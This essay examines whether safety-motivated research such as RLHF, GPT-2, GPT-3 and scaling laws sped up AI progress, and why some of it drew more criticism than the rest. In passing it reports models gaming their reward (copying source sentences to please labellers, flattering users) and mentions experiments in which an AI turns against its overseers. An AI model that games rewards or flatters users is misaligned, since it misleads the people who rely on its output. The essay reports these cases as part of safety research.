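# Uneven Scrutiny of Safety Research That Advanced AI Capabilities

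## The research in dispute and the ideas needed to judge it

Some research meant to make artificial intelligence safer has also made it more capable, or at least easier to sell. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method of training a model to produce outputs that people prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind gave it its modern form in 2017, partly because they worried that AI systems would pursue goals their designers didn't intend. In late 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot whose conversational manner came from RLHF. In Christiano and Wiblin's *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), a set of lectures by one of the method's inventors, the host Rob Wiblin calls RLHF "a key technique that made ChatGPT possible".

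Wiblin meant that as praise. Others in the AI safety field complain that a group worried about dangerous AI helped bring it closer. They make similar complaints about OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, and about the papers on scaling laws, which developers could use to predict how much better a model would get if they made it bigger. Safety researchers have also produced benchmarks and training methods that plausibly helped developers, but these seem to attract much less blame. Perhaps RLHF and the large models did more harm than the rest and deserve more blame. Perhaps the criticized research did more good than harm and the critics are wrong about it, or perhaps critics criticize whatever is famous.

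The dispute is about what is usually called a *capability externality*. Economists use "externality" for a side effect on people outside a transaction, such as factory smoke. A capability externality is a gain in AI capabilities, or in the money and effort that go into them, that follows from safety-motivated research. "Capabilities" are what an AI system can do, as distinct from whether it does what people want. "Safety-motivated" research is any research whose authors said, at the time or later, that they did it to reduce risks from AI. The definition is deliberately broad about how the gain comes about. A paper might contain a technique that makes every model stronger, or it might make no model stronger but lead to a product that prompts investors to put more money into AI.

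### How RLHF works

A language model predicts text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on a huge quantity of writing, mostly from the web. This makes it good at continuing documents, but users rarely want that. One remedy is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further on examples of good answers. It requires people who can write good answers, and it also has a subtler defect. As Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the training objective measures only the probability the model assigns to the human-written text, so it does not distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a different synonym.

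In RLHF, people judge answers instead of writing them. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the combination of collecting feedback, fitting a reward model, and optimising the original model against that reward model.

One of the Reddit posts that Stiennon and colleagues used is by a twenty-year-old man who wants tips for his first ever date. He is cycling to the beach tomorrow with someone he met at a festival. One model's summary mentions the beach and includes a question about what to bring. A second model's summary adds that this is his first date, that they are cycling there, and that he is nervous. A paid labeller reads the post and picks the better summary, say the second.

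That choice becomes one data point for the reward model, a separate network that reads a post and a summary and outputs a single number. Its training pushes the number for the preferred summary above the number for the other. More exactly, the gap between the two scores stands for a probability:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If the reward model gives the nervous-cyclist summary 1.5 and its competitor 0.5, it predicts that a labeller will prefer the nervous-cyclist summary about 73 per cent of the time. When labellers disagree with its predictions, training adjusts the scores. After tens of thousands of such comparisons, the model can score summaries that no person has read.

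Then comes the reinforcement learning. The language model writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm nudges the language model towards whatever scored well. This happens over and over with no human involved, which is the whole economy of the method. There is one safeguard. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever the model's probabilities drifted from those of the supervised model it started as:

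$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}(y|x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y|x)}$$

Here $x$ is the post, $y$ the summary, $\pi^{\text{RL}}$ the model in training, $\pi^{\text{SFT}}$ the supervised model, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty for drifting from the supervised model. The penalty matters because the reward model only approximates human preferences. When Stiennon and colleagues relaxed it, summaries at first improved and then got worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

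Training with human feedback does not specify what labellers should prefer, so they can reward accuracy, politeness or persuasiveness. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged this and warned that someone could use human feedback to train a model to manipulate people.

### From a backflip to InstructGPT

The idea of learning from human preferences is older than any of the papers in dispute. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) cite a long line of earlier work and say that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as two papers by Riad Akrour and co-authors from 2012 and 2014. They applied it at a larger scale, training deep neural networks to play Atari games and move simulated robots, whereas Akrour's systems had handled small problems with hand-coded features. People watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and chose between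 them. With 900 such choices, in less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, for which nobody knew how to write a reward. On the first page, Christiano and colleagues give the safety reason for the work, which is that a hand-written reward often produces behaviour that satisfies the formula but not the person who wrote it. They write that communicating real objectives would be "a significant step" towards fixing this.

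*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to language, using a version of GPT-2. With 5,000 comparisons, the model learned to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and labellers preferred the results to the untuned model's at least 86 per cent of the time. But when trained to summarise with 60,000 comparisons, it mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source, apparently because labellers in a hurry used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. In another run, a bug flipped the sign of the reward overnight, and the model learned to write fluent, sexually explicit text whatever the prompt. The paper's safety argument was that several proposals for scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise AI on tasks that people cannot easily check unaided, have humans and machines discuss a problem in words,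 so reward learning needed to work on language.

Stiennon and colleagues largely fixed the summaries. They used bigger models, collected labels in large batches, and kept in close touch with the labellers, who agreed with the researchers 77 per cent of the time. People preferred summaries from their small feedback-trained model to human-written ones in 61 per cent of comparisons, compared with 43 per cent for a supervised model about ten times its size. The researchers said they were partly motivated by a longer-term concern that, while a false summary is easy to spot, the mistakes of more powerful systems would be subtler and more dangerous.

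*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) brought RLHF into a product. Earlier papers had trained models for one task at a time, but this team trained GPT-3 on the whole range of requests that OpenAI's customers typed in, from brainstorming to rewriting. Labellers much preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3. The paper presents the work as part of a programme to align AI with human intentions, and RLHF as a building block for later attempts to align systems more capable than people.

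The paper argued that developers may not bother to align a model if doing so makes it worse at other things, so safety needs techniques that barely reduce performance. RLHF seemed to be one. On this view, commercial appeal is a virtue in a safety method because it gets the method adopted. The later dispute concerns this same appeal, which a critic who wants AI to arrive later would consider harmful.

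InstructGPT also complicates the definition of capabilities. Ouyang and colleagues note that GPT-3 could already answer questions about code if the user prompted it carefully, whereas InstructGPT did so when simply asked. By the strict definition, some of the improvement was in the model's tendency to follow instructions, and its underlying abilities may have changed little. That distinction will not matter to a customer who can now get a usable answer and previously could not. This is one reason to count money and effort in the externality as well as ability.

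### GPT-2, GPT-3 and scaling laws

OpenAI introduced GPT-2 in 2019. It was trained to predict the next token of web pages, and it turned out to be passable at tasks such as summarising and answering questions without any training for them. Its largest version had about 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. OpenAI at first withheld that version because it feared misuse.

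GPT-3 followed in 2020, with the same basic method and 175 billion parameters. Users could often get it to do a new task by putting a few examples in the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues report that training it took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computation. One petaflop/s-day is the computation done in a day by a machine that performs a million billion operations a second.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its data and its training compute. OpenAI researchers published the best-known ones for language models in January 2020. Stiennon and colleagues found a small regularity of this kind. Each doubling of their reward model's size raised its accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, and each doubling of its training data raised it by about 1.1. Someone who trusts such a pattern can estimate how accurate a larger model will be before paying to train it.

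None of these is a safety technique in the way that RLHF is, and people disagree about how far safety motivated them. But some of the same people worked on both these and RLHF, which gives critics some basis for treating the whole output as one project. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, co-wrote the GPT-2 and GPT-3 papers and the RLHF papers of 2017, 2019 and 2020. Tom Brown, first author of the GPT-3 paper, also worked on the 2017 and 2019 RLHF papers.

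### Four questions

People arguing about this research tend to shift between four questions: what the authors intended, what the work caused, what anyone could have foreseen, and how much criticism it drew. Answering one does very little to answer the others.

*Intention* is hard to judge even when papers state their purposes, because they state more than one. Christiano and colleagues open by saying that learning without a hand-written reward would "greatly expand the possible impact of deep RL", and only then turn to misalignment. Ziegler and colleagues call their line of work important "both from a capability and safety perspective". Researchers also write their stated motives for reviewers, employers and colleagues, so these statements are decent evidence that safety was one of the reasons for the work but poor evidence of how much it mattered. Good intentions also don't determine what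 effect the research has.

*Causation* is harder because it requires a comparison with something nobody observed. The counterfactual effect of a piece of work is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Suppose a laboratory publishes a new battery chemistry in 2030 that a competitor would have found independently in 2031, and by 2040 every electric car uses it. The laboratory's counterfactual effect is the one-year head start and its consequences, rather than all those cars.

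The example leaves out several complications. The head start may shrink over time, or it may grow if investors build factories during it. The competitor's date is a guess. If delays of one year and five years are equally likely, the expected head start is three years. An older chemistry might have worked nearly as well, in which case even a long head start matters little. If the car also needed a new motor, it depended on both inventions, so each inventor can truthfully claim the whole effect. Across a field, such claims add up to far more than the progress that took place.

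The papers offer evidence on both sides of the question of whether RLHF would have been developed anyway. Akrour's work shows that the idea existed years before 2017, and Ziegler and colleagues report that a separate group, Böhm and co-authors, was training a summariser on human ratings at the same time as they were. Somebody would probably have developed the idea, but this is much weaker evidence about when someone would have built the expensive version. Böhm's group used ratings of about 2,500 summaries, far short of tens of thousands of comparisons and a model the size of GPT-3. Stiennon and colleagues also report that they could not afford to test their method against supervised training on an equivalent amount of high-quality human demonstrations, which is the comparison one would most like to have.

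*Foreseeability* depends on what people knew at the time, which hindsight bias makes hard to reconstruct for a reader who has used ChatGPT. The papers offer some evidence, because they discuss possible harms. Stiennon and colleagues discuss manipulation, toxic text, bias and job losses; Ouyang and colleagues discuss misuse and the concentration of power. Neither paper mentions the possibility that the method would draw money into the field and bring stronger systems sooner. Perhaps nobody could have foreseen this, or the authors did but thought a research paper was the wrong place to say so, or they should have thought harder.

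*Criticism* depends on the critics as well as the work. Scrutiny here means published criticism or examination of research for its effect on the pace of AI progress. It surely responds to real effects, but also to how many people read a paper, whether they know its authors, and whether a product later made the result impossible to miss. Silence about a paper may mean that people examined it and found it harmless, or that nobody looked, and counting complaints cannot distinguish the two. To show that the scrutiny is unfair, one would need a work that drew less of it even though its effects were about as large and about as easy to foresee.

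## What was criticised, and when

In February 2019, nearly four years before ChatGPT, critics publicly accused OpenAI of keeping its language model GPT-2 to itself and exaggerating how dangerous it was. This was almost the reverse of the later complaint, as they did not object that OpenAI had built the model too soon.

### The row over GPT-2

OpenAI published its announcement, *Better language models and their implications*, on 14 February 2019. It released a technical paper and a much smaller model at the same time, but withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset. It feared misuse, including misleading news stories, impersonation and spam. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that it might be the wrong one. It also accepted that some other researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped at best to give the field more time to discuss what such systems would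 do.

In the announcement, OpenAI wrote that the techniques behind GPT-2 were so basic to the field that nobody could control such research "without slowing down the progress of AI as a whole". OpenAI meant this as a difficulty with controls, though some of its later critics would have seen slowing AI as a reason to adopt them.

Academic language researchers were mostly unimpressed. A day after the announcement, Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, reported their two main complaints, that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to get into the news. Zachary Lipton (2019), in *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues*, a post on his blog Approximately Correct, described how Anima Anandkumar, another machine-learning researcher, had accused OpenAI of using the danger as clickbait. Lipton thought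 the accusation had some merit. He also thought OpenAI might be sincere, since he had trained networks to fake product reviews in 2015 and believed the danger was real. The secrecy puzzled him because GPT-2 looked to him like ordinary progress. Any of dozens of good laboratories might have matched it within a month or two, so withholding one copy would achieve little.

Others objected to how OpenAI had handled the release. Matt Gardner, a language researcher quoted in The Next Web's *Who’s afraid of OpenAI’s big bad text generator*, complained that journalists had seen the large model while no researcher he knew of had. The digital-rights group EFF took no position on whether OpenAI should have released the model, but it disliked the unsupported hints of danger.

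GPT-2 was hard to dismiss as nothing special. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* pointed to LAMBADA, a test in which a model must predict a word from the broad context of a passage. It is usually scored by perplexity, which is very roughly the number of words a model is choosing between. GPT-2 scored 8.6, the previous best was 99, and people score one or two. That is a large improvement, but it doesn't answer Lipton's point that everyone else was heading the same way.

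The same magazine, The Gradient, had also published Hugh Zhang's case for release, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). Zhang argued that governments have to restrict destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, but that deceptive ones, such as photo editing, lose most of their power once the public knows about them. He therefore thought secrecy made deceptive technologies more dangerous, and concluded that withholding GPT-2 was unnecessary for safety and "detrimental to future progress in AI". This counts as scrutiny by the definition used here, because Zhang was criticising OpenAI for its effect on the pace of AI, although his objection was that it slowed AI down.

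OpenAI released the model in stages over the rest of the year. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) explained that the gaps gave OpenAI time to study the risks and benefits of each size before publishing the next. By August, OpenAI had found no malicious use of the versions already out and knew of five groups that had replicated the model, according to the DeepLearning.AI news item *How to Share Dangerous AI*. OpenAI released the full version in November.

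People in AI policy liked the decision much more than the researchers did. *GPT-2 Kickstarted the Conversation About Publication Norms in the AI Research Community*, from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, describes largely positive reactions among people working on AI governance, who were glad that somebody had started to develop rules for publishing risky research. It also describes how Connor Leahy, an independent researcher, replicated GPT-2 and announced that he would release it in defiance of OpenAI, but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. Leahy later co-founded Conjecture, an AI safety company discussed below.

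The complaint about GPT-2 reversed mostly because different people were making it, and there is little sign that many people changed their minds. The critics in 2019 were largely language researchers who wanted to use and check the model. Those who now say GPT-2 helped start a race are mainly people in the AI safety field or journalists who have listened to them.

GPT-3 was over a hundred times larger than GPT-2, but the writer Gwern recalls in *Scaling hypothesis* that its release in May 2020 drew remarkably little interest from researchers. OpenAI held no media campaign, and Gwern describes what public discussion there was as mostly dismissive. People had argued in 2019 about OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model, but few argued about the release of a more capable one.

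### After ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Eleven days later Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 RLHF paper, discussed the prospects for alignment on Slack with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture. Alfour was pessimistic partly because he saw laboratories racing each other, and he was talking to one of RLHF's inventors, so this would have been an obvious moment to ask whether the method had sped up AI.

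The published summary of Alfour and Christiano's disagreements contains no such accusation. Alfour's worries about the race were that little money would go to alignment and that hardly anyone could turn it into useful research. He expected alignment to receive 1 to 5 per cent of investment, while Christiano expected 5 to 50 per cent. They discussed whether RLHF would work. Christiano broadly agreed that it would not help with Alfour's main concern, that a well-behaved AI system would become part of a larger system that nobody had aligned. The summary does not list GPT-3 or scaling laws as points of disagreement.

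The direct argument about RLHF came in January 2023, when Christiano published a defence of his work on it. He argued that RLHF had done little to speed up AI and had been a sensible first step towards harder safety research. Richard Ngo (2026), in the discussion of his essay *What just happened?*, complained that the original version of Christiano's defence didn't mention ChatGPT. Commenters soon raised it. One guessed that ChatGPT had caused the equivalent of about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and credited most of its success to RLHF. Christiano disputed both claims. The argument continued into February, when commenters cited Microsoft's new Bing chatbot as evidence.

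During this exchange Christiano wrote that the main argument that safety-minded researchers had done harm was that they had helped to train language models, and that RLHF was not the main problem. As an inventor of RLHF, he had an interest in this view, but it deserved more attention than it got. If he was right, his critics should have focused on his work training language models instead of RLHF.

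Later in 2023, Casper and colleagues surveyed more than 250 papers to catalogue RLHF's problems. Most of those problems concern whether the method works. But when they announced the survey, they added that RLHF seemed to have undergone a sort of "capabilities capture", in which its contribution to capabilities had become more prominent than its contribution to safety. They were more critical of developers who relied on RLHF as if it were enough than of the people who had invented it. Large models and scaling laws were outside the survey's scope.

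Two books then brought the argument about safety research to a general audience. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) is a history of OpenAI, and Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* covers its rival DeepMind. The passages Ngo quotes from them criticise the building of large models and hardly mention RLHF.

Dario Amodei told Hao in 2019 that OpenAI wanted a language model strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values, so that people could give it feedback. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was thus a reason to build a bigger model. Amodei also said that OpenAI looked for systems that posed some of the difficulties of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do whatever people can, to prepare for AGI itself. Hao replies that this makes sense only if AGI was coming anyway, and she thinks it wasn't. She argues that the race to build enormous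 models could only have started at OpenAI, because of its billionaire backers, its ideology and its chief executive Sam Altman's skill at raising money. Ngo agrees that safety arguments backfired but thinks Hao goes too far, because computing power was getting cheaper and somebody else would have built large language models eventually.

Mallaby writes that the scaling up of GPT-2, which Amodei, Geoffrey Irving and Christiano favoured, was the "starting gun" in a destabilising race. According to Mallaby, Irving knew when he moved from OpenAI to DeepMind that OpenAI had unreleased models more than ten times the size of GPT-2, and he urged his new colleagues to catch up. Mallaby writes that DeepMind had been in a race without realising it.

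Christiano told Ngo that he had not supported the scaling. If that is correct, Mallaby's readers will blame Christiano for a project he opposed. People on the forums blame him for a different project, which he led.

Ngo's own essay, published in August 2026, has a much longer list. Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, argues that safety researchers at the leading companies pushed AI forward while persuading themselves and others that this was safety work. He criticises OpenAI's work on RLHF, its scaling of GPT-2 and GPT-3, and WebGPT, a model trained to browse the web that he calls ChatGPT's direct predecessor. He also criticises DeepMind's first large language model, Gopher, and its RLHF-trained chatbot, Sparrow, as well as Anthropic's papers on how to build a helpful assistant.

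He doesn't know what to conclude about the scaling-law paper. He says it did a lot to persuade academic researchers that AGI was plausible, but he is inclined to approve of scientific communication. He had also criticised Amodei for being unwilling to hold the paper back, but retracted the criticism after readers showed him more evidence. He praises Anthropic's early interpretability research, which tried to work out what goes on inside a neural network, and doesn't discuss the benchmarks that safety researchers have built.

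Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, was one of the people who answered Ngo. Marks accepted that many of Ngo's examples had made AI more commercially valuable, but he wanted a more careful account of what the same research had done for safety before he would agree that it had made things worse. This argument was more focused than the one in early 2023, when participants could not agree on whether RLHF had mattered commercially at all.

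### Comparing the amounts

In this comparison of works, only criticism that concerns the pace of AI counts as scrutiny. Many people criticise RLHF because it makes models flatter their users, or because it may fail on systems cleverer than the labellers, but those criticisms don't count here.

Comment counts can overstate scrutiny because some comments are about other subjects. Among the first three dozen or so comments under Christiano's defence, about two-thirds deal with ChatGPT, investment and the speed of progress. The rest discuss whether RLHF makes models behave more like agents, or how to stage experiments in which an AI turns against its overseers, so the raw total would overstate the scrutiny by about half. The discussion of Ngo's essay is longer than the essay, but it covers the whole history of the field and can't sensibly be divided between RLHF and GPT-3.

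The table below compares the documents. "None here" means none among the documents described above. Critics or authors may well have published elsewhere.

| Work | Posts or papers centred on it | Published defence by an author | Ngo's essay | Books, as Ngo quotes them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Christiano's defence, with about two dozen early comments on pace; the survey by Casper and colleagues, in part | Christiano, January 2023 | Blamed at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic | A reason for wanting stronger models |
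| GPT-2 | Several in 2019, mostly about withholding it | OpenAI defended the staged release | Blamed, as part of the push to scale up | Mallaby's "starting gun" |
| GPT-3 | None here | None here | Blamed, together with GPT-2 | Covered by Hao's general charge against massive models |
| Scaling-law papers | None here | None here | One ambivalent passage and one retracted criticism | Absent |

RLHF has been debated in by far the most detail. The large models get more criticism than RLHF in the books, which probably have more readers than any forum thread. The scaling-law papers have drawn the least criticism on every measure.

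I would not put much weight on the exact gaps, and neither should anyone else who counts this way.

 

A published defence gives critics a place to respond, so the work it defends ends up with more recorded criticism. Christiano's retrospective, for example, has a long argument underneath it. Ngo gives him some credit for writing it and notes that almost none of the other people who most influenced the field have done the same. An author who publishes no defence of a scaling paper will seem to have attracted less criticism, but may deserve more of it.

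The choice of documents also affects the result. Most of the criticism after ChatGPT's release comes from LessWrong and a couple of related forums, where Christiano had been active since 2010 and many readers knew his work. Ngo picked the book passages because they support his view that safety arguments backfired. A critic who published in a newspaper or an academic journal could easily be missing.

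Some of the criticism was made only in private. The commenter who put ChatGPT's effect at $10 billion said he had been arguing for two years that RLHF would remove obstacles to commercial use, and only some of those arguments took place online. Ngo admits he once downvoted a post about the safety field's relations with AI companies because he feared alienating OpenAI. Someone who joined DeepMind's communications and policy staff in 2018 commented on Ngo's essay that the company steered researchers away from discussing existential risk in public. Researchers in that position were unlikely to publish criticism of their employer's language models.

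These omissions probably don't affect every work equally. Outsiders could read and dispute the RLHF papers, but the decision to train a much larger model was made inside OpenAI, where Ngo believes Christiano objected to it. GPT-3 may therefore have met more opposition from OpenAI employees than the published record shows.

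## The case that the criticism is deserved

In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo complains that safety researchers set out to advance alignment faster than capabilities, did something closer to the reverse, and mostly haven't explained in public what went wrong. He wouldn't give much power to people with that record, or to a community that tolerated it. He doesn't claim to know that speeding up AI was bad for the world, because that would require reasoning about consequences on a scale at which he doesn't trust himself.

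A defender can't answer Ngo's criticism just by showing that ChatGPT would have been developed anyway. But Ngo has to show how people were reasoning, which is harder to establish than what they built.

### Arguing from marginal effects

According to Ngo, the field planned to advance alignment "differentially", meaning that a project could speed up AI as long as it advanced safety more. Researchers therefore had to estimate the counterfactual effect of their work. The future could go so many ways that someone who already wants to do a project can usually find a scenario in which it helps.

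Suppose a researcher wants to train a larger model. If rivals are about to train one anyway, she does little harm by going first. If they aren't, she will have a long lead, which she can use to study the model carefully. Either argument might be sound. But they rest on opposite assumptions about the rivals and both end with her training the model, so her beliefs about the rivals can't have decided the matter.

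Ngo is especially suspicious of the claim that somebody else would do it, because in 2022 the most likely people to do it were other safety-minded researchers. DeepMind and Anthropic were developing their own chatbots, and their teams could make the same excuse about OpenAI. The earlier battery example assumed that the competitor would find the new chemistry in 2031 whatever the first laboratory did. That assumption fails if the competitor is hurrying because it expects the first laboratory to publish. Ngo compares people who rely on such estimates to an investor who believes the market is in a bubble but promises to sell before it bursts. Meanwhile, the investor's purchases inflate the bubble. In the first post of his series, also called *What just happened?*, he calls the same habit "jumping down the slippery slope", where people think an outcome is so inevitable that their own contribution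 hardly matters, and end up as one of the main forces behind it.

Ngo's evidence that people were rationalising, rather than making honest mistakes, is partly about himself. In 2022 or 2023 he heard Sam Altman argue that faster progress in algorithms would help safety by using up spare computing power before more accumulated, and he accepted the argument. He later learned that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add to the computing power, and concluded that Altman had not been honest about his motives. Ngo says he had avoided considering that possibility, and that prestige was a large part of why he joined OpenAI.

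This is good evidence about Ngo but weaker evidence about everyone else, whose motives he mostly infers from their arguments and jobs. One commenter pointed out that Ngo now gets a good deal of approval for criticising the field, so he may still be following his incentives.

### What people said in public

Rationalising does less damage when colleagues point it out, and Ngo thinks they seldom did so in public. He could find no public criticism of OpenAI by Christiano from Christiano's time there, although he understands that Christiano internally opposed scaling language models. Christiano had made good predictions about how AI would develop, and Ngo thinks people took this as a reason to trust OpenAI's strategy too. He adds that he and most other alignment researchers at the company did no better.

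Some colleagues did object in private. In the comments on *What just happened?*, someone who was on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team recalls arguing with everyone involved in WebGPT about its safety rationale. The theory was that a model able to look things up would be more honest, which the commenter thought was obviously wrong. An outsider deciding whether to trust or join OpenAI couldn't have known that anyone there thought so.

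Silence can also mean agreement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which spent years on the theory of aligned AI, is known for being blunt. He liked the paper by Stiennon and colleagues on summaries, and was pleased that the team had realised the method breaks down when optimised too hard and had measured how much. When a commenter brought this up, Ngo called it surprising and conceded that it might move him a little towards thinking that RLHF had been a reasonable bet that only looks bad in hindsight. If Yudkowsky approved of the work, fear of offending powerful people can't be the whole reason so few people complained about it.

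Researchers also had little to gain from restraint. Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, says his group discussed several ways to get more out of language models in early 2023, such as giving them a scratchpad to think on. The group saw these as easy ways to advance capabilities and wrote nothing about them. It got almost no credit for this, and for the next couple of years it had trouble keeping people and raising money. Kulveit thinks a version of the group that had pursued the ideas might have grown and made its members better known. Part of his point is that nobody can check how good the unpublished ideas were.

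Ngo proposes that people state publicly which beliefs an important decision rests on, and say so when those beliefs turn out to be wrong. The argument of early 2023 includes an example of what happens otherwise. The commenter who put ChatGPT's effect at $10 billion remembered Christiano saying, before ChatGPT, that RLHF was unlikely to matter so much commercially, because if it did, people who cared only about capabilities would already be working on it. Christiano answered that his position had always been that somebody would do RLHF sooner or later. The commenter admitted he might be misremembering, a question that a dated public statement would have settled.

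### A defence that left out ChatGPT

Christiano eventually explained his reasons publicly in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (January 2023). Ngo calls its arguments "very defensive" and thinks Christiano was defending his past self when he should have been evaluating what he had got right and wrong.

The layout of the piece supports this to some extent. Christiano sets out the benefits of RLHF, takes up four objections, and finds none of them persuasive. He does say that the most damaging objection would be that the whole approach of training AI on human evaluations can't work, because then most of the benefits he claims wouldn't be real. But someone who had examined the work fairly and still thought it was good would write something similar.

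The omission of ChatGPT from Christiano's main text is a better reason for suspicion. Eight weeks after OpenAI released it, he wrote that RLHF was not very important to the bottom line. A footnote does mention ChatGPT, but Christiano says there that he added it long afterwards. Ngo also objects that Christiano left out a striking result from the InstructGPT work, in which labellers preferred a small model trained with RLHF to a version of GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size. The researcher Beth Barnes told Ngo that this figure probably overstates the benefit of RLHF, since the model had trained on the labellers' own preferences. Ngo came to accept that the overstatement might be large, but he still thought the omission looked bad, because Christiano should have said so if he distrusted the result.

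So on Ngo's view, Christiano could be right about the effect of RLHF and still deserve the complaint. That position is coherent, but this particular complaint goes too far. Although leaving ChatGPT out of the essay was a serious omission, Christiano didn't avoid the subject. When commenters raised it, he argued with them at length and explained why it hadn't changed his mind. Elsewhere in the same discussion, he came close to Ngo's own view. Writing about riskier experiments, he accepted that people probably underestimate the dangers of their own work, both because they are attached to it and because the least worried people are the ones who do it, and he thought outside oversight was a reasonable response.

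### Work that supports other work

In a reply to commenters, Ngo divides safety research into levels. Direct work tries to solve the hard parts of the alignment problem. Supporting work tries to bring about more direct work, and each lower level supports the one above it.

In Ngo's history, which he admits is simplified, MIRI did direct work, and so did Christiano before he joined OpenAI. At OpenAI, Christiano turned to RLHF, which was supporting work because it would give researchers a simple method to build on and study. Amodei then scaled up language models, partly because research like Christiano's needed stronger ones. People came to see Amodei as typical of people who cared about alignment, and Ngo thinks this reputation helped Amodei build Anthropic.

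Research needs supporting work, just as vaccine developers need freezers, but it is easy to keep doing that work without checking whether anyone is still doing the research it is meant to support. The justification can eventually become circular. Suppose a company trains a large model because its alignment team needs one to study. The team teaches the model to follow instructions, and customers like it. The company says the sales are good for safety because they fund the alignment team, which now needs a larger model. Each step can be defended, but nobody has worked on how to supervise a system smarter than its supervisors.

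Ngo doesn't accuse any individual of believing an argument like this. He thinks the field as a whole can no longer tell circular justifications from sound ones, because the term "alignment research" has stretched to include building better products. His earlier *Defining alignment research* tried to separate alignment from capabilities work along two axes. He has since decided the term is too corrupted to serve as a rallying cry.

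Ngo says that the series of RLHF papers differs very little from what a far-sighted person who only wanted stronger AI would have done. Christiano's theoretical proposal, iterated amplification, would combine many models that imitate people into a more capable system, and he argued for it largely on the grounds that imitation is safe. The papers then added reinforcement learning because it performed better. Ngo sees the same pattern in the chatbots that DeepMind and Anthropic built.

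The resemblance to product work is weaker evidence than he suggests. Sam Marks of Anthropic points out in the comments that many of the most obvious faults in AI products are failures to do what the user wants. Almost any progress on alignment will therefore make the products sell better, so sincere safety research and disguised product development would look much the same at this stage.

The top level of the picture is also open to dispute. Wei Dai, commenting on the series' first post, *What just happened?*, says that MIRI itself planned for years to build a self-improving AI with a small team. Ngo suspects that Dai is overstating this, and replies that MIRI's plan began with theory and so could fail without doing much damage. That may be the best argument for starting at the top level, since a theorist who is wrong about how to align AI has only wasted some years, while an engineer who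 is wrong may also have helped to build it.

### Capabilities capture

A better test is whether the harder work that RLHF was meant to support ever followed. In the 2023 announcement of their survey, Casper and colleagues recall that Christiano had described RLHF as a basic solution that would make it easier to work on more challenging problems. He hoped it would be followed by methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge, and recursive reward modelling, in which people use AI assistants to help them judge answers. Casper and colleagues think RLHF became the industry's default instead of a step towards harder problems, and they call this "capabilities capture".

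Their argument doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Even if Christiano was sincere, and right to develop RLHF in 2017, companies could still have stopped at the step that made money. The argument is therefore a poor basis for blaming him, unless he should have foreseen that they would stop there.

Ngo agrees that the next step more or less never came. He knows of only two attempts at more principled research on scalable oversight at OpenAI and says neither got very far, while Anthropic handed more and more of the checking to AI systems. His account is somewhat too bleak. Before Christiano left OpenAI in 2021, his team had begun to study simple tasks in which people needed an AI's help with the parts, and Marks now leads a whole team on scalable oversight. Still, a few studies and a team are small compared with a method the entire industry adopted, and it is fair to ask a researcher who called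 his work a first step how much further work followed.

Christiano would probably accept the question. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he rejects any vague association between progress on RLHF and progress on alignment, and says research needs an argument that it addresses an important failure.

### Whether critics must estimate the harm

A commenter named Lukas objected that Ngo had not established how much damage was done, which surely matters if he wants to discredit a way of doing research because of that damage. The researchers thought that acceleration was bad, other things being equal, but that a project's benefits could outweigh it. To show that they failed by their own standards, Ngo would have to compare the harm with the benefits. Marks wanted a similar comparison, because he said he was following a policy like Christiano's and would change it if it had made things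 worse.

Ngo told Marks that this would mean evaluating counterfactuals that he doesn't think anyone can evaluate reliably. Christiano has tried to estimate some. He guesses that his own work at OpenAI brought powerful AI forward by a few days. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he guessed one or two weeks for ChatGPT and listed several things that could change that figure.

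Lukas then suggested that Ngo could make his case another way, by showing that the researchers' arguments were so bad, or changed so much over time, that rationalisation explained them better than honest reasoning did. Ngo agreed that he was trying to do this. He complained that people hint at a counterfactual without spelling it out, and don't revise their views after an event like ChatGPT. He proposed a norm of treating an appeal to a hard-to-judge counterfactual as rationalisation by default, unless the person making it has shown a lot of integrity, for instance by publicly criticising a boss's research strategy.

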